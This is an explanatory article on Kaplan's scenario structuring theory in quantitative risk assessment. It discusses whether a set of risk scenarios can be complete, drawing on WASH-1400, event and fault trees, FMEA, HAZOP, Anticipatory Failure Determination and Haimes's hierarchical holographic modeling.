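# Scenario structuring theory and the completeness of a set of risk scenarios

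## What is a risk scenario, and why should the list be complete?

Scenario structuring theory is the part of quantitative risk assessment concerned with finding the ways a system can go wrong. The American risk analyst Stan Kaplan developed it with several co-authors, largely out of work on nuclear power plants, though he also applied the ideas to investments and agricultural pests. Its basic unit is the risk scenario, a course of events that departs from the plan and ends in some outcome of interest, usually a harmful one. For example, a pump stops, the backup pump fails to start, and a reactor core overheats. A risk assessment is essentially a list of such scenarios, with a likelihood and a consequence for each. Missing scenarios are much harder for a reader to find than errors in the listed likelihoods and consequences.

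### Three questions and a set of triplets

The theory rests on a definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, in which $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

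$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, defines risk by the same three questions. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the agency's short history of the subject, traces them to Kaplan and Garrick's article.

One example is a house over one year. The figures are only illustrative, and we assume that at most one of these events happens during the year.

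| Scenario | Probability | Loss (dollars) | Probability of a loss at least this large | Probability times loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1.00% | 5,000 | 3.25% | 50 |
| Burst pipe | 2.00% | 10,000 | 2.25% | 200 |
| Fire confined to the kitchen | 0.20% | 50,000 | 0.25% | 100 |
| Fire that destroys the house | 0.05% | 400,000 | 0.05% | 200 |

The rows run from the smallest loss to the largest, so adding up the probabilities from the bottom gives the fourth column. Plotted against the loss, that column forms a descending staircase, and Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through it called the risk curve. The last column adds up to an average loss of 550 dollars a year, a kind of number they distrust. The burst pipe and the fire that destroys the house each contribute 200 dollars to it, even though the fire would ruin a family without insurance and the pipe is only a nuisance.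 Multiplying probability by loss hides this difference, so they prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

A scenario's likelihood may be a frequency, if the situation repeats, or a probability, if it happens only once, like a mission to Mars. When the situation repeats, or an analyst can imagine it repeating, but the frequency is unknown, Kaplan (1997) recommends in *The Words of Risk Analysis* a probability distribution over the possible frequencies.

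### Each line is a class of scenarios

"Burst pipe" covers many possible courses of events. The pipe may be in the attic or under the sink, it may split or only leak slowly at a joint, and the owners may be at home or away for a month. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about a "pipe break" in a reactor, which covers many kinds and sizes of break, each with slightly different damage. Almost every scenario on a list is therefore a scenario class, a group of similar scenarios that the analyst lists as a single entry, and its single damage figure represents a range.

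The classes must not overlap. Suppose the household adds a line for "electrical fault". A short circuit that burns the house down now belongs to two lines, so adding up the probabilities counts it twice. Kaplan and Garrick stated this requirement in a footnote in 1981, and Kaplan and his co-authors included it in a refined definition in 2001.

Classes also make omissions harder to spot, because a class can be on the list even though nobody has considered its worst scenarios. An owner who puts 10,000 dollars beside "burst pipe" is probably thinking of a leak that someone notices the same day. The month-long leak is also a burst pipe, but the figure doesn't account for it.

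### What a missing line does to the total

In his 1997 notation Kaplan writes the definition with a small "c" after the closing bracket:

$$R = \{\langle S_i, L_i, X_i \rangle\}_c$$

Here $L_i$ is the likelihood, and the "c" stands for "complete". Kaplan explains that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". This follows from defining risk as the set of triplets, because an incomplete set describes a different risk. For example, a list that omits fire describes the risk for a house that cannot burn down.

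Deleting the last line of the table lowers the calculated average loss from 550 to 350 dollars a year, a drop of 36%. The chance of any loss barely changes, from 3.25% to 3.20%, but the chance of losing more than 50,000 dollars falls to zero. A household that used the shorter list to choose its insurance would conclude that 50,000 dollars of cover was enough for any loss.

Restoring that line and deleting the burglary instead lowers the average loss by only 9% and leaves the chance of a very large loss unchanged, but it cuts the chance of any loss by almost a third. How much an omission matters therefore depends on which line is missing and which number the decision is based on. For the insurance decision, the rare and ruinous line matters most. Rare lines are also those a household is least likely to know from its own experience.

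Kaplan and Garrick tell a story from Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching inside was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, but the story also illustrates an incomplete list, because the man's triplets did not include a scenario with the snake.

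The story also shows that the definition is loose. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick first say that a table is the risk if it contains all the scenarios "we can think of". The man's list met that standard, since he had no reason to think of a snake, but it was badly incomplete by Kaplan's 1997 wording because it lacked the one scenario that mattered. An analyst can know that a list meets the 1981 standard but can't know from the list alone that it meets the 1997 one.

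### The objection to the Reactor Safety Study

The question of completeness became pressing with the Reactor Safety Study, also known by its report number, WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear regulator, began the study in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Commission led a team of more than 50 people, who produced a draft in 1974. The newly founded Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version in October 1975. According to Bartel, the study was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates risk from modelled accident scenarios.

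In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric at Hanford, where reactors made plutonium for American weapons, proposed breaking a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and calculating its probability from theirs. Eight months later the company recognised that it could not get realistic figures this way, partly because, according to Bartel, its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure.

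The 1974 draft drew about 1,800 pages of comments from some 90 organisations and individuals. Kaplan and Garrick summarise one of the main criticisms through an imaginary critic. The critic argues that a risk analysis is a list of scenarios, and that every analysis is incomplete because the real list is infinite and any analysis is finite. However careful the analysts have been, the critic worries about the scenarios they did not think of, and so will not trust the result and is "never going to be satisfied".

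They accept the critic's point about risk analysis but reject the implied conclusion that nobody should build reactors. Whatever society does instead also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so they argue that incompleteness cannot count against one option in particular. They are right that every analysis will be incomplete, but the unlisted part may be larger for some options than for others, and that difference can change which option is better. For example, a century of accidents will have revealed many of an old technology's scenarios, while a new technology has no such record.

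Some critics named particular omissions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) reproduces several of their complaints with the study team's replies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear programme, objected that the team had not tried to estimate the probability of sabotage. Resources for the Future, a research institute, thought that deliberate acts by a plant's own staff were "very possibly more important" than the technical failures in the study. The team answered that no method existed for estimating how often sabotage would succeed, and that its consequences could not exceed those of the worst accident already on the list. This reply limits the consequences of sabotage, the third member of the triplet, but gives no value for its likelihood, the second member.

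The team answered the general objection by saying that it had never claimed to include every conceivable accident, and that it only needed to include enough of the significant contributions to risk that adding more would not change the result. This aim is sensible and close to Kaplan's "at least all the important ones", but it is hard to show that a team has achieved it. A team can estimate the risk from scenarios it examined and set aside as too improbable. To say that further scenarios would not change the result, it also needs some idea of the risk from those it never examined.

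In March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through electrical cables. The draft had discussed large electrical fires without quantifying their risk. For the final report, the team estimated the chance of a core melt from such a fire at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), compared with about 5 in 100,000 for all the failures inside the plant that it had already counted. The fire estimate was a fifth of the earlier total, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged that it did not significantly change the results. The estimate applied only to Browns Ferry, however, because the team had too little data on fires to calculate a general one.

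Congressman Morris Udall asked for an outside review of the study. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he said he did so because scientists were discontented and because the study had been used to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. In 1977 the Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method but criticised much of its execution in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action contributed as little to the risk as the study team had concluded.

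The group was divided over scenarios that nobody had identified. Some members had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others reasoned that precursors of any major unlisted accident would have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation, and that none had, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. These members thought that unknown scenarios might at most multiply the estimated risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel, another physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

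The record of core melts could not show whether the list of scenarios was nearly complete. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. At the estimated rate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number over that period was 0.015. If missing scenarios had made the true rate ten times higher, the expected number would still have been only 0.15, and the chance of seeing no core melt about 86%. A clean record was therefore likely even if the list lacked nine-tenths of the risk. This was the reason for the appeal to precursors, which are more frequent than core melts, though someone has to recognise them as precursors.

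### Three senses of "complete"

Lewis and colleagues complained that discussions of completeness easily end in the superficial answer that all such analyses are incomplete by definition. The dispute mixed three questions that are better treated separately.

One question is whether the classes logically cover every possibility. An analyst can ensure this simply by adding a last line for whatever the other lines leave out, and Kaplan and Garrick propose such an "other" category. Adding "any other loss" to the list for the house makes it logically complete, but the household learns nothing new about its house and still has to find a probability for that line.

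Whether analysts recognise the important scenarios depends on what they know. Lewis and colleagues asked whether the study team had enough engineering insight to write down all the potentially significant sequences. No rule for drawing up lists can guarantee that analysts have this insight. For example, the man in Los Angeles could have added an "other" line to his list and still put his hand in the mailbox.

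The risk from scenarios left off the list, or grouped under "other", must also be small enough for the decision at hand. Lewis and colleagues held that this kind of analysis cannot be complete in the mathematical sense, and that what matters is reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing. They considered a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. On the team's own figures, the Browns Ferry fire falls well short of that. A different decision may need a stricter or looser threshold. For example, the list without the house-destroying fire is good enough for choosing a door lock but useless for choosing insurance. Recognising a scenario also doesn't settle whether the remainder is small. Both sides of the argument over the Reactor Safety Study had recognised sabotage, but neither had a probability for it.

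## How are risk scenarios derived from a description of success?

In Kaplan's method, the analyst writes a clear description of the success scenario, $S_0$, in which everything happens as it should, before listing any failures. Kaplan pictures $S_0$ as a trajectory through the system's state space, which is the set of all conditions the system could be in. A risk scenario must leave this trajectory at an initiating event and then continue to an end state.

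Suppose an apartment building has a water tank on its roof. A pump starts at midnight and fills the tank, and a switch stops the pump when the water reaches the full mark. If the water keeps rising, an alarm wakes the caretaker, who turns the pump off by hand. The residents use the water during the day.

An analyst can describe the tank at time $t$ by the water level $h(t)$ and by $u(t)$, which is 1 when the pump is running and 0 when it is not. The success scenario is then a curve $x_0(t) = (h_0(t), u_0(t))$, and a risk scenario $x_i(t)$ follows that curve up to the time $t_i$ of the initiating event:

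$$x_i(t) = x_0(t) \ \text{ for } t \le t_i, \qquad x_i(t) \neq x_0(t) \ \text{ for some } t > t_i$$

If the switch fails, the curves separate when the tank is full, because the pump stops in $S_0$ but keeps running in the risk scenario.

This picture lets the analyst follow $S_0$ in order, from one midnight to the next, and ask at each point what could happen instead, but it doesn't limit the number of answers. Kaplan describes finding scenarios as "part science and a large part art".

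### Drawing the trees

Each initiating event starts a tree of scenarios, which branches according to what happens next. Kaplan calls this an outgoing tree, and engineers usually call it an event tree. For the failed switch, the branches depend on whether the alarm sounds and whether the caretaker wakes up. If he wakes up, he stops the pump and nothing is damaged. If he sleeps through the alarm, or the alarm is silent, water overflows the tank and floods the top floor.

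Suppose the alarm fails one time in ten and the caretaker sleeps through it one time in five. The chance of a flood after a switch failure is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. If the switch fails on one night in 1,000, the building can expect a flood about once in ten years. (These figures are only illustrative.)

The analyst can also start with an end state and work backwards to its possible causes, which produces an incoming tree, or fault tree. A top floor might have flooded because the tank overflowed, the tank split, or the pipe that feeds it burst. The last two causes are not in the event tree because neither begins with a failed switch.

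The fault tree also reveals a mistake in the calculation. For the tank to overflow without waking the caretaker, the pump must keep running and the alarm must stay silent. The analyst traces both events back to their causes and finds that a single float operates both the switch and the alarm. If the float jams, the alarm is certain to fail, and the chance of a flood is 1 instead of 0.28.

Kaplan's remaining option is to start from a middle state, such as "water above the full mark" for the tank, and draw trees in both directions. Working backwards, the analyst may realise that the caretaker sometimes overrides the switch to get extra water before a planned shutdown, and could forget to turn the pump off. Working forwards, the analyst may notice that in winter the spilled water can run off the roof and freeze on the pavement, where somebody slips. The analyst can find both the override and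 the fall without having put them on a starting list.

None of these trees includes a resident who turns on a tap and gets no water, because none of the analyst's starting points leads to that outcome. Drawing trees builds on a list of starting points, which the analyst has to get from somewhere else.

### The starting lists of FMEA and HAZOP

Two common engineering methods differ mainly in how they supply this list. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the system's components. *Anticipating Failures with Substance-Field Inversion* (Ruhe, 2003) explains that analysts take the ways each component can fail as initiating events and work out the middle and end states that follow. FMEA therefore uses outgoing trees. Analysts usually score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

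For the water tank, the list of components includes the switch, which can stick in either position. If it sticks in the "off" position, the pump never starts and the residents wake up to dry taps. This scenario is missing from the trees above. However, analysts generally consider one component failure at a time, so they can easily miss combinations. They may also never consider the caretaker's override, because he isn't a component.

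A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts with deviations. The team goes through a diagram of the plant section by section, combining quantities such as flow, level and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, usually a middle state, so the team looks back for its causes and forward for its consequences. "More level" in the tank is the middle state already discussed. "Reverse flow" leads to a new scenario, in which water runs back down the filling pipe through a leaking valve after the pump stops, and the tank is empty by morning.

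Both lists are finite, since a plant has a limited number of parts and a HAZOP team uses a limited number of guide words. A team can therefore consider every starting point on its list, but it may still miss scenarios that begin at one of them.

### Inventing failures

Kaplan also told his fellow risk analysts about a Russian approach to finding scenarios. TRIZ, the Russian acronym for the theory of inventive problem solving, is a collection of techniques for solving engineering problems that Genrich Altshuller began developing in the 1940s. *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage* (Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov, 2018) traces the application of TRIZ to failures to Voluslav Mitrofanov, a founder of the Leningrad University of Technical Creativity. His student Boris Zlotin originated subversion analysis, also called sabotage analysis, in 1977 and developed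 it with Alla Zusman in 1984. The method later reached the United States, where Ideation International produced software for it under the name Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD).

The analyst asks how to make the system go wrong, rather than what can go wrong. This interested Kaplan because it turns finding a scenario into an inventive problem, to which all the techniques of TRIZ apply. *Hazard/threat identification* (Jensen and Aven, 2017) likewise describes the basic idea of AFD as inventing harmful events rather than searching for them. *The experience of the Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) method* (Proseanic, Tananko and Visnepolschi, 2000) says that people resist thinking about unpleasant possibilities and tell themselves "it can't happen here". Someone whose job is to cause a failure has less reason to avoid such thoughts.

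In 1999 Kaplan, Visnepolschi, Zlotin and Zusman published *New Tools for Failure and Risk Analysis*, a book on Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) and the theory of scenario structuring. According to Domb's *Book Review*, the book first shows how analysts build scenario trees with FMEA, HAZOP and other methods, and then introduces two forms of AFD. Analysts use AFD-1 to explain a failure that has already happened and AFD-2 to predict future failures.

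Proseanic and colleagues used AFD-1 on a vehicle whose engine speed slowly rose and fell at idle and under cruise control. They first inverted the problem by asking how to produce a slow oscillation. They then found seven ways in which people deliberately produce oscillations, including positive feedback, resonance and an unstable control system. Finally, they checked whether the vehicle contained everything each mechanism needs, which TRIZ calls its "resources", and found that it did for almost all seven.

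To choose between them, the team looked at when the trouble occurred. It began after the engine switched to idle or cruise control, and only when nobody was controlling the speed by hand. This suggested that the control system was the cause. Tests supported the explanation that delays in the feedback loop made the controller amplify small oscillations it should have cancelled. The whole procedure took a month.

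AFD-2 has no observed failure to start from. Chybowski and colleagues give its steps, following the 1999 book, roughly as follows:

1. State the original problem.
2. Describe the success scenario.
3. Invert the problem, so that the task is to cause a failure.
4. Write down the obvious ways to do this.
5. List the available resources, such as materials, energy, space, time and information.
6. Consult a knowledge base of known ways to cause harm.
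7. Invent further ways with ARIZ, a step-by-step TRIZ procedure for difficult problems.
8. Look for ways to make the harm worse and to hide it.
9. Analyse the harmful effects.
10. Find ways to prevent or eliminate them.

*New Risk Assessment for Innovation Management* (Zeihsel, Thurnes and Visnepolschi, 2012) describes a simplified application at a North American chemical plant. A minor leak of smelly but harmless gas had upset people in the neighbourhood, which included a school, and the plant called in AFD specialists. The specialists exaggerated the problem by asking how to make the leak blow up a gasholder containing more than 100 tons of pressurised liquid gas, which the staff regarded as a fantasy.

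A closer look showed that the plant had two gasholders whose contents could react explosively with each other. Both were connected through the same ventilation line to a scrubber, a device for cleaning waste gas. The line had two valves left over from the plant's installation. If either closed, the gases could mix in one of the gasholders and explode. A human mistake or a computer fault could have closed one at any time in the plant's ten years of operation. The company welded a rod to the manual valve's wheel to keep it open, and disconnected the automatic valve.

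Zeihsel and colleagues say that nobody had recognised the danger despite regular safety checks with techniques like HAZOP. The case is good evidence that inverting the question can uncover a serious scenario that earlier checks missed, but weaker evidence that HAZOP could not have uncovered it. "No flow" in a ventilation line is an ordinary HAZOP deviation, and a closed valve is an obvious cause, so the earlier teams may have done the study badly or left out that line.

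The triplet also needs a likelihood. Zeihsel and colleagues consider likelihood very hard to estimate for invented failures, and instead ask whether the resources for the failure are available. Knowing this is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't give a probability. At the chemical plant, the resources for an explosion were available for ten years and no explosion happened.

### Is the list exhaustive?

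Ungvari (1999), in *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet*, says the purpose of AFD is to identify "an exhaustive list of potential failure scenarios", but in the same comparison with FMEA he rates its thoroughness only as "good to excellent". Zeihsel and colleagues, one of whom worked for Ideation, claim an "almost comprehensive" set. Proseanic and colleagues say in their discussion that "no possible mechanism could be missed", but in their abstract they write "nearly all possible hypotheses".

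Their argument is that everything a failure needs must already be present in the system or its immediate surroundings. Let $M$ be the set of all mechanisms that can produce an effect $E$, let $r(m)$ be the resources that mechanism $m$ needs, and let $R$ be the resources present. The possible causes of $E$ are then

$$C(E) = \{\, m \in M : r(m) \subseteq R \,\}$$

This is correct, but it gives a complete list of causes only to an analyst who knows all of $M$ and $R$. Proseanic and colleagues look for $M$ in patents, on the internet and in interviews with experts. This approach is reasonable for oscillations, which engineers have studied for a very long time, but less reliable for a new technology, where some mechanisms may be unknown to everyone.

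Listing $R$ can be just as hard. At the chemical plant, the first description of the system included only one of the two gasholders, and the explosion depended on the other. For prediction, the analyst also needs to know every harmful effect $E$. In AFD-1, $E$ is known because the failure has already happened, but in AFD-2 the analyst has to think of it. The claim to be exhaustive is therefore much weaker for AFD-2, which is the form a risk assessment needs.

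Even a small system has many combinations to check. Chybowski and colleagues applied a later variant of AFD to a proposed device that heats a ship's hull to surround it with steam bubbles and reduce drag. They listed 14 functions and about 30 resources, or more than 400 pairs, and identified 18 potential failures. They covered only the operating phase, and the only accident on their list was the ship running aground, so collisions with other ships were left out. They don't claim that the list is exhaustive, but it shows that even a careful application can fall far short of that.

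Independent evidence on AFD is scarce. Silva and Carvalho, who compared it with FMEA in 2019, noted that few real cases were available. In *Determinação antecipada de falhas*, Soares (2014) examined two products from a household appliance maker that had failed in use despite an FMEA during development. One was an air conditioner that stopped cooling. A single engineer applied AFD after the failure and suggested blockages in the pipes, the filter and a narrow tube called the capillary.

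But the company's FMEA had already listed a blocked capillary. It scored 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and the product, 210, was the highest in the part of the table that Soares reproduces. The space for actions beside it contained only a dash. Soares concludes that AFD could usefully complement FMEA. However, the company seems to have listed the scenario and failed to act on it, so this case provides little evidence about whether AFD can fill gaps in a set of scenarios.

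Several master's theses from the University of Stavanger in Norway examine AFD for offshore work. *Failure prediction for subsea plug and abandonment* describes a model for predicting failures when sealing off old undersea wells, in which the analyst works both forwards from events and backwards from consequences. This method revealed six unwanted consequences that were missing from the earlier list, but others may still be missing.

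In the 2014 thesis *Strengths and weaknesses of anticipatory failure determination*, Adesanya considers AFD as a way of identifying "black swans", events so surprising that nobody would have predicted them. Adesanya turns to the method because traditional risk assessment has not coped with such events, and gives the goal of AFD-2 as identifying all possible failures that have not yet occurred. No method can identify a truly unpredictable event, but many surprises are combinations of things that people already knew about. The plant's staff, for example, could see the gasholders, the shared line and the valves. AFD is good at getting a team to combine such facts, but it is weak where nobody on the team knows the relevant effect, because nobody will then include it in $M$ or ask for it as $E$.

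AFD's users have also found more ordinary gaps. In another Stavanger thesis, *Extension and modification of anticipatory failure determination approach based on I-TRIZ*, Sunday (2014) argues that both forms of AFD have weaknesses and proposes an AFD-3. According to Chybowski and colleagues, AFD-3 responds to possible limitations in predicting failures from human and organisational errors, bad ergonomic design and manufacturing defects. *A Study of Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) based on Scenario Analysis Methods* (Yun, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds scenario analysis to help users form hypotheses about failures. These additions would be unnecessary if the original procedure already produced an exhaustive list, so AFD is better seen as a good way to add scenarios to a list.

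### Harm while the system works as designed

Ungvari's more basic objection to FMEA and HAZOP is that analysts using these methods follow the design intent. They write down what the system is meant to do and then consider what happens if it doesn't. He argues that they also do this in the same frame of mind as the engineers who designed the system, and engineers don't like to admit that their designs can fail.

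Ungvari's example is a handgun, whose function is to shoot a bullet. An analyst who follows the design intent might list a jammed cartridge or a broken firing pin. But when a child takes the gun to school and shoots another child, the gun works as designed, so the analyst has no failure that leads to the death. Ungvari calls such a use a "prohibited" function and says that conventional techniques leave it out. He adds that analysts should also consider functions that a system performs insufficiently or excessively.

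This last complaint does not hold for HAZOP, whose guide words include "more" and "less". The handgun example is harder to answer, because an analyst who considers changes in the bullet's speed or direction would not be led to think of a school.

The handgun may also be a problem for Kaplan's theory, depending on how the analyst writes $S_0$. If $S_0$ is only that someone pulls the trigger and a bullet leaves the barrel, the school shooting follows $S_0$ throughout and is not a risk scenario. If $S_0$ also includes the owner keeping the gun in a locked cabinet and firing it only at a shooting range, the scenario departs from $S_0$ when the child gets hold of the gun. The theory can therefore count the shooting as a risk scenario, but only if the analyst has already thought about who might use the gun and where.

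The water tank has the same problem. In a hot summer the water warms up and *Legionella* bacteria multiply in it, and a resident who breathes in spray from the shower gets Legionnaires' disease. The pump and the switch work perfectly, so the water level and the pump's state follow $x_0(t)$ exactly. An analyst who describes the tank only by $h$ and $u$ therefore cannot distinguish this scenario from success. The analyst could detect the departure by adding the water temperature to the description and a safe limit for it to $S_0$, but would probably think of doing so only if they already knew about *Legionella*.

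An analyst could avoid this by defining success as the absence of harm. Kaplan does so for an experiment in which researchers give laboratory animals doses of a substance, where $S_0$ is the animal remaining healthy. Any illness is then a departure from $S_0$, whether or not something malfunctioned. But "nobody gets hurt" is not a sequence of events, so the analyst can no longer go through it step by step looking for places where something else could happen.

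Starting from the harm also avoids relying on the design intent. An analyst who asks how to get a child shot will quickly think of the school, because everything required for the scenario is available there. Ungvari presents this as an advantage of AFD, but an engineer who draws a fault tree for "a child is shot" can reach the same scenario. Both methods require someone to name the harm first, and a person who thinks of the gun only as a machine may not. Yacov Haimes's hierarchical holographic modeling addresses this problem by describing the same system from several perspectives.

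## How does hierarchical holographic modeling produce a set of scenarios?

The systems engineer Yacov Haimes proposed hierarchical holographic modeling (HHM) in 1981. He thought a large system has too many sides for one model to represent. A map of a city's water pipes, for example, doesn't show who may take water from the river, who pays for repairs, or when the pipes will need replacing. In *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, Haimes (2004) repeats his original argument that documenting a system's parts and aims together with its economic, political, legal and other aspects "is quite impossible with a single model analysis and interpretation".

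Haimes therefore describes the same system several times, each from a different perspective. He calls the perspectives head-topics and divides each one into subtopics, which appear as boxes in a diagram. The method's name is an analogy with holography, which records an object so that a viewer can see it from several angles.

The perspectives often belong to different people. Thadathil (1983), a dissertation on the mathematics of HHM, pointed out that existing methods for large systems mostly suited those run by a single planning group. Some systems have several groups in charge, whose goals only partly overlap. For example, a city's engineers, its finance department and the water regulator might each describe the city's water supply differently.

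### A city's water supply

A small HHM for such a city could have four perspectives with two boxes each.

| Perspective | Box | What must happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Treatment | Chlorine kills the bacteria in the water | The chlorine runs out |
| Technical | Distribution | Pumps and pipes carry water to every street | A main bursts |
| Organisational | Staffing | A trained operator is on duty on every shift | Nobody covers for a sick operator |
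| Organisational | Purchasing | Supplies arrive before stocks run out | A clerk forgets to reorder chlorine |
| Legal | Water quality | Samples stay within the legal limits | A sample contains too many bacteria |
| Legal | River permit | The city may take as much water as it needs | A court reduces the permitted amount |
| Temporal | This summer | The reservoir lasts until the autumn rain | A drought empties the reservoir |
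| Temporal | The next 30 years | The city replaces pipes before they wear out | The council keeps postponing the work |

If a court reduces the permitted amount, every pump and pipe still works. An analyst using FMEA, which starts with components, would probably miss this scenario, but one starting from the legal perspective would readily find it.

### From boxes to scenarios

The last two columns of the table show how HHM fits into Kaplan's theory. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), a short book chapter, treats the whole diagram as a picture of the success scenario $S_0$. Each box stands both for actions or results that must occur for success and for the set of risk scenarios in which at least one of them fails. The chapter concludes that combining these sets (taking their union) gives a complete set of risk scenarios. HHM is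 then a method of scenario structuring, like FMEA, HAZOP and AFD.

This conclusion follows from a rule of elementary logic. Let $A_j$ be all the courses of events that meet every requirement in box $j$, and let $B_j$ be all those that fail at least one. Success means meeting the requirements in all $n$ boxes:

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \cdots \cap A_n$$

Anything outside $A$ must fail a requirement somewhere, so it falls into at least one box:

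$$A^c = B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \cdots \cup B_n$$

The proof covers only the requirements that somebody has written down. Suppose a factory upstream releases a new chemical for which the law sets no limit. The chlorine still kills the bacteria, the samples stay within the legal limits and the other six requirements hold, but the residents fall ill. This scenario fits none of the boxes. Rewording the requirement "Samples stay within the legal limits" as "The water is safe to drink" would include the scenario, but, like an "other" line, the new wording would not help anyone think of the chemical.

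The choice of what counts as harm also limits which scenarios the union includes. One of Haimes's examples is an HHM of deliberate attacks on the computers that control the pumps and valves of a water utility in a city of 10,000 people. It has eight head-topics (function, hardware, software, human, tools, access, geography and time) and 35 subtopics, and Haimes measures the damage as a reduction in the flow of water. The city buys treated water from a neighbour. If that water arrived contaminated, the flow would be normal, so the model has no place for the scenario. This is reasonable in a study of computer attacks, but even a complete union would cover only attacks that reduce the flow.

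Those who use HHM usually claim less completeness for it than the 2001 chapter does. Haimes writes that it identifies "nearly all" of a system's risks. *A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure* (Haimes, Lambert and colleagues, 2002) describes its own eight perspectives on Virginia's roads as "not complete" and adds that an HHM "is never finished". *Assessing and Managing Risks to Information Assurance* (Lamm, 2001), a thesis on military information security that Haimes supervised, lists working out the HHM's "level of completeness" among the unsolved difficulties. Lamm adds that the analyst's knowledge, creativity and imagination limit the perspectives. These statements fit the chapter's claim only if "complete" in the chapter refers to the requirements written so far.

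### Why the boxes overlap

Suppose the clerk forgets to reorder chlorine, the treatment plant runs out, and a sample then contains too many bacteria. This one course of events belongs in three boxes of the table: purchasing, treatment and water quality.

If the chance of a failure in a given year is 2% for purchasing, 3% for treatment and 2% for water quality, adding them up gives 7%. But if there is a 1% chance that all three fail together, and they never fail in pairs, the sum counts this 1% three times. The chance of at least one failure is only 5%. In general,

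$$P(B_1 \cup \cdots \cup B_n) \le P(B_1) + \cdots + P(B_n)$$

so overlapping boxes can exaggerate the total probability but cannot understate it. The boxes may therefore cover everything and still break Kaplan and Garrick's rule that classes must not overlap, unless the analyst takes the further step of making them disjoint.

Real HHMs overlap in the same way. In city XYZ, the managers were most worried that a disgruntled employee might dial in to the control system and shut off valves and pumps. This attack fits under "employees", "unauthorized use" and "modems", which belong to three different head-topics. In their Virginia study, Haimes and colleagues put the bombing of a power facility under the road system's dependence on other systems, although "bombing" also has its own box under deliberate attacks.

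The overlap between categories makes counting scenarios harder but helps analysts find them. An analyst who doesn't think of the dial-in attack when considering modems has another chance when considering employees. If the categories didn't overlap, only one of them would lead the analyst to the attack.

### Cutting hundreds of scenarios down to a few

An HHM easily produces more scenarios than anyone has time to analyse. Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert (2002), in *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling*, proposed a method with eight phases for choosing the most important ones. The study of Virginia's roads explains how each phase works:

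1. **Scenario identification.** Draw the HHM and break its boxes down into specific failures. The Virginia team, for instance, split bombing into attacks on road structures, the road itself, roadside buildings and small objects such as signs.
2. **Scenario filtering.** Keep the scenarios that matter to the current user, given that person's responsibilities, time horizon and level of decision-making.
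3. **Filtering by two criteria.** Rate each scenario's likelihood from "unlikely" to "frequent" and its effect from "no effect" to "loss of life". Combine the ratings into a level of severity, and usually set aside the low and moderate levels.
4. **Evaluation by many criteria.** Judge the remaining scenarios on eleven points, such as whether a failure would be hard to detect, impossible to reverse or likely to spread to other systems.
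5. **Quantitative ranking.** Replace the verbal likelihoods with probabilities, taken from data or expert judgement, and filter again.
6. **Risk management.** Compare the costs and benefits of different ways to deal with what is left.
7. **Safeguarding against missing critical items.** Check how the chosen measures perform against the scenarios that earlier phases removed.
8. **Operational feedback.** Use the experience gained to improve the earlier phases.

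The Virginia team illustrated phase 3 with five scenarios. Three stayed on the list because they could kill people: a major car bombing, a major rail accident near a motorway, and heavy rain that causes road accidents. The team rated the car bombing and the rail accident as unlikely. The filter removed the other two scenarios, which were a minor accident involving a vehicle with hazardous cargo but no spill, and the bombing of a power facility that puts traffic signals out of action.

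### Operations other than war

The method's main published application was to the United States Army's "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping and humanitarian relief, with Kosovo as the test case. According to Haimes, the study used four HHMs. One described the host country, another what the United States could provide, and a third allies and relief organisations. The fourth described the objectives of different users and coordinated the other three. The host country model drew on military doctrine, four earlier operations and brainstorming, and covered subjects from health care and water to culture and local armed forces.

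Haimes reports that the HHM had 265 subtopics, which decision makers could reduce to the 5 to 15 most critical, or at most 6% of the total, in four filtering phases. He doesn't say how many subtopics each phase removes.

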